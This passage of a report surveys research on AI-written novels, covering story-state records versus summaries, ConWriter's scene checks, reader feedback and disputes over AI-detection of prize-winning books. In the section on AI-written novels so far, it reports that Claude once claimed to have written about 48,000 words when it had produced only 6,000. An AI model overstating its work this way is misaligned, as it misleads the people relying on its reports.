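The model can also reread earlier chapters, search them and correct factual mistakes. After finishing a chapter, it updates the record. For one 110,700-word story, the final record listed 17 characters, 153 events and 6 open promises, and was about a sixth as long as the story.

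Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler method in which the same model works from the same outline and rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words in the closing chapters.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek V4 Flash, summary | DeepSeek V4 Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
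| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no clear difference at 10,000 words, but it helped more as stories got longer. With the record, neither model did much worse at 100,000 words than at 10,000. A 100,000-word story cost about $1.32 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

One pair of stories, whose plot depends on who was born after 1990, shows how a summary can introduce errors. With the summary method, a doctor says in an early chapter that she was born in 1961. A later summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and near the end the story gives her a full date of birth in February 1963. With the record, the doctor's description repeats the same birth year to the end.

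A record can also preserve a mistake. In another story, GPT-5.6 Luna called a bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane a few chapters later. The new name went into the record, and the model used it for the rest of the book. It could have searched for the original name, but it almost never searched.

Wan and Chen tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 20,000-word stories. The rate was 8.4 with the full system, 9.4 without the record, and 9.8 without the tools for looking back and correcting. Those tools probably helped mostly by letting the models reread, because the models made at most two or three corrections per story on average.

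### Checking each scene before going on

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system published in August, adds the kind of check that might have caught the renamed bishop. A model writes the story scene by scene, and before each scene the system lists what must already be true, what the scene has to change and what must not happen. For the ferry scene, the lists might say that the brother is dead, that the heroine has to miss the crossing, and that nobody may mention the brother as if he were alive.

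ConWriter then checks the draft against these lists and the earlier facts, and has the model rewrite only the faulty sentences. It gives extra scrutiny to passages where the model seemed uncertain. A scene that still fails after several attempts never enters the record, so later scenes can't build on it.

The team tested this on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. At 12,000 words, ConWriter halved DeepSeek V4 Flash's error rate from 0.66 to 0.33, or from roughly 16 reported errors across the 20 stories to about 8. At 3,000 words, it cut the rate by 87%. In a comparison on five of the prompts, ConWriter used about eight times as many tokens as writing the story directly.

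Repeated correction can also fail or create new problems. At 6,000 and 12,000 words, GPT-5 often failed to fix the errors that ConWriter flagged, or fixed them but broke the length requirement, so the team couldn't get reliable results.

Longer stories didn't always have higher error rates. When three models wrote without ConWriter, their average rate was 0.41 at 3,000 words, 0.44 at 6,000 and 0.36 at 12,000. The ConWriter team suggests that models behave differently at different lengths, and that a few errors can add little to the rate in a long, coherent story. With only 20 stories per length, chance could also explain the pattern. The judge read whole stories, as in the original benchmark, so it may have missed more errors in the longest ones. Wan and Chen avoid most of that problem by judging only the closing chapters. In their tests, error rates from 20,000 words up rose slightly with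 length when the model worked from a summary, but not when it used the record.

The two studies' scores aren't comparable. When it wrote directly, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.66 in the ConWriter tests but 9.3 in Wan and Chen's, at similar lengths. The studies used different judges and instructions, and Wan and Chen counted every contradiction their judge reported. Such scores can show which method works better, but not how many contradictions a novel contains. Neither team ran its judge on published human novels, which also have continuity errors, so these studies don't show how far AI is from a professional's standard.

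### Consistent stories can still be dull

A model can avoid contradictions by writing a story in which little happens, but a good novel also needs a plot that builds, varied scenes, a distinctive voice and an ending that makes earlier events matter more.

Wan and Chen also had DeepSeek V4 Pro rate the writing. It scored the 100,000-word stories written using the record at 9.2 out of 10, about the same as the short ones. But the study included no human readers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is from the same family as one of the two models that wrote the stories.

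Human readers have been more critical. *AutoFiction*, presented at a 2026 workshop, describes a platform with 41 AI-generated books where readers can comment on chapters and individual paragraphs. In early feedback, readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but said the books often failed in long-range coherence and prose quality, with repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue. This feedback is better evidence than a model's rating of what a whole book is like to read, though the books may not represent what the newest models can do.

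A model trained to write better prose can still produce inconsistent plots. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion weights that learned to plan from outlines based on human books. It beat much larger models on the paper's tests of writing quality, but it followed its own plan less closely as a book went on, which made the story less consistent.

AI stories also tend to have recognisable plots. *StoryScope* (2026) collected stories by human authors and five models for the same 10,272 prompts. A classifier scored 68% at identifying which of the six sources had written each story, using only features of the narrative and ignoring prose style. Guessing would score about 17%. Readers might notice these patterns only after reading several AI novels.

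AI does well in blind comparisons of short texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words by trained writers and by AI. Readers preferred the AI's excerpts after it had been trained on the complete works of the author it was imitating. Readers can't tell AI short stories from human ones, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

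A 450-word excerpt can show whether a writer has a voice, but it is less than half a percent of a novel, too little to show whether the plot reaches a satisfying conclusion. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that the publisher Castalia House is planning a blind test with whole novels. AI Central has produced AI-assisted novels and expects AI to win.

### AI-written novels so far

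In *I asked AI to write a novel. It’s not so bad*, the journalist David Corn (2026) reports that he gave Claude a one-paragraph premise about a failed novelist who secretly submits a chatbot's book, and that Claude produced a fifteen-chapter novel within minutes. Libero's *Hanno fatto scrivere un romanzo a un’intelligenza artificiale* says that in an earlier attempt, Claude claimed to have written about 48,000 words when it had produced only 6,000.

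Corn found the finished book tense and readable, though predictable. It felt like a draft, with chapters that were too short, underdeveloped minor characters and far too many similes. None of these faults is a contradiction, so a consistency test would not have detected them.

Other people have automated more of the process. AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026) describes three detective novels for which the person supposedly supplied only the genre. One model wrote the outline and character sheets, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted, criticised and rewrote each chapter, for about $20 a book. The person still had to step in because the point of view kept changing in the early chapters. The first book went on sale on Amazon, which shows that AI can produce a full-length book for little money but doesn't show whether readers enjoy it.

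Novels written largely by AI are already common. *StoryScope* reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the figure doesn't show how much planning or editing people did.

Some much more successful novels have also been suspected of being AI-written. Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* sold nearly 35,000 copies in France in five weeks and won several prizes before an anonymous account posted a Pangram result classing it as almost entirely AI-written. Orélien and the French publisher deny this. In *Did AI write the French book of the year?*, Thomas (2026) notes that Pangram sometimes flags texts written long before ChatGPT, and that critics accuse it of penalising Orélien's creolised French. But when a blogger ran 20 of Orélien's texts from 2010 to 2017 through Pangram,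 it classed 14 as human, six as mixed and none as AI.

In October, the novel dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt over the AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). Orélien has stopped trying to prove that no AI was involved, though this isn't an admission that it was. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) discusses a similar case in which Pangram rated an award-winning Peruvian novel 99% AI-generated.

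If these accusations are true, prize juries have admired text that AI wrote. But a detector only estimates whether AI produced the wording, not whether a person devised the plot, chose the best of many drafts or reworked the ending. Even a correct result would therefore be weak evidence that AI can write a good novel on its own.
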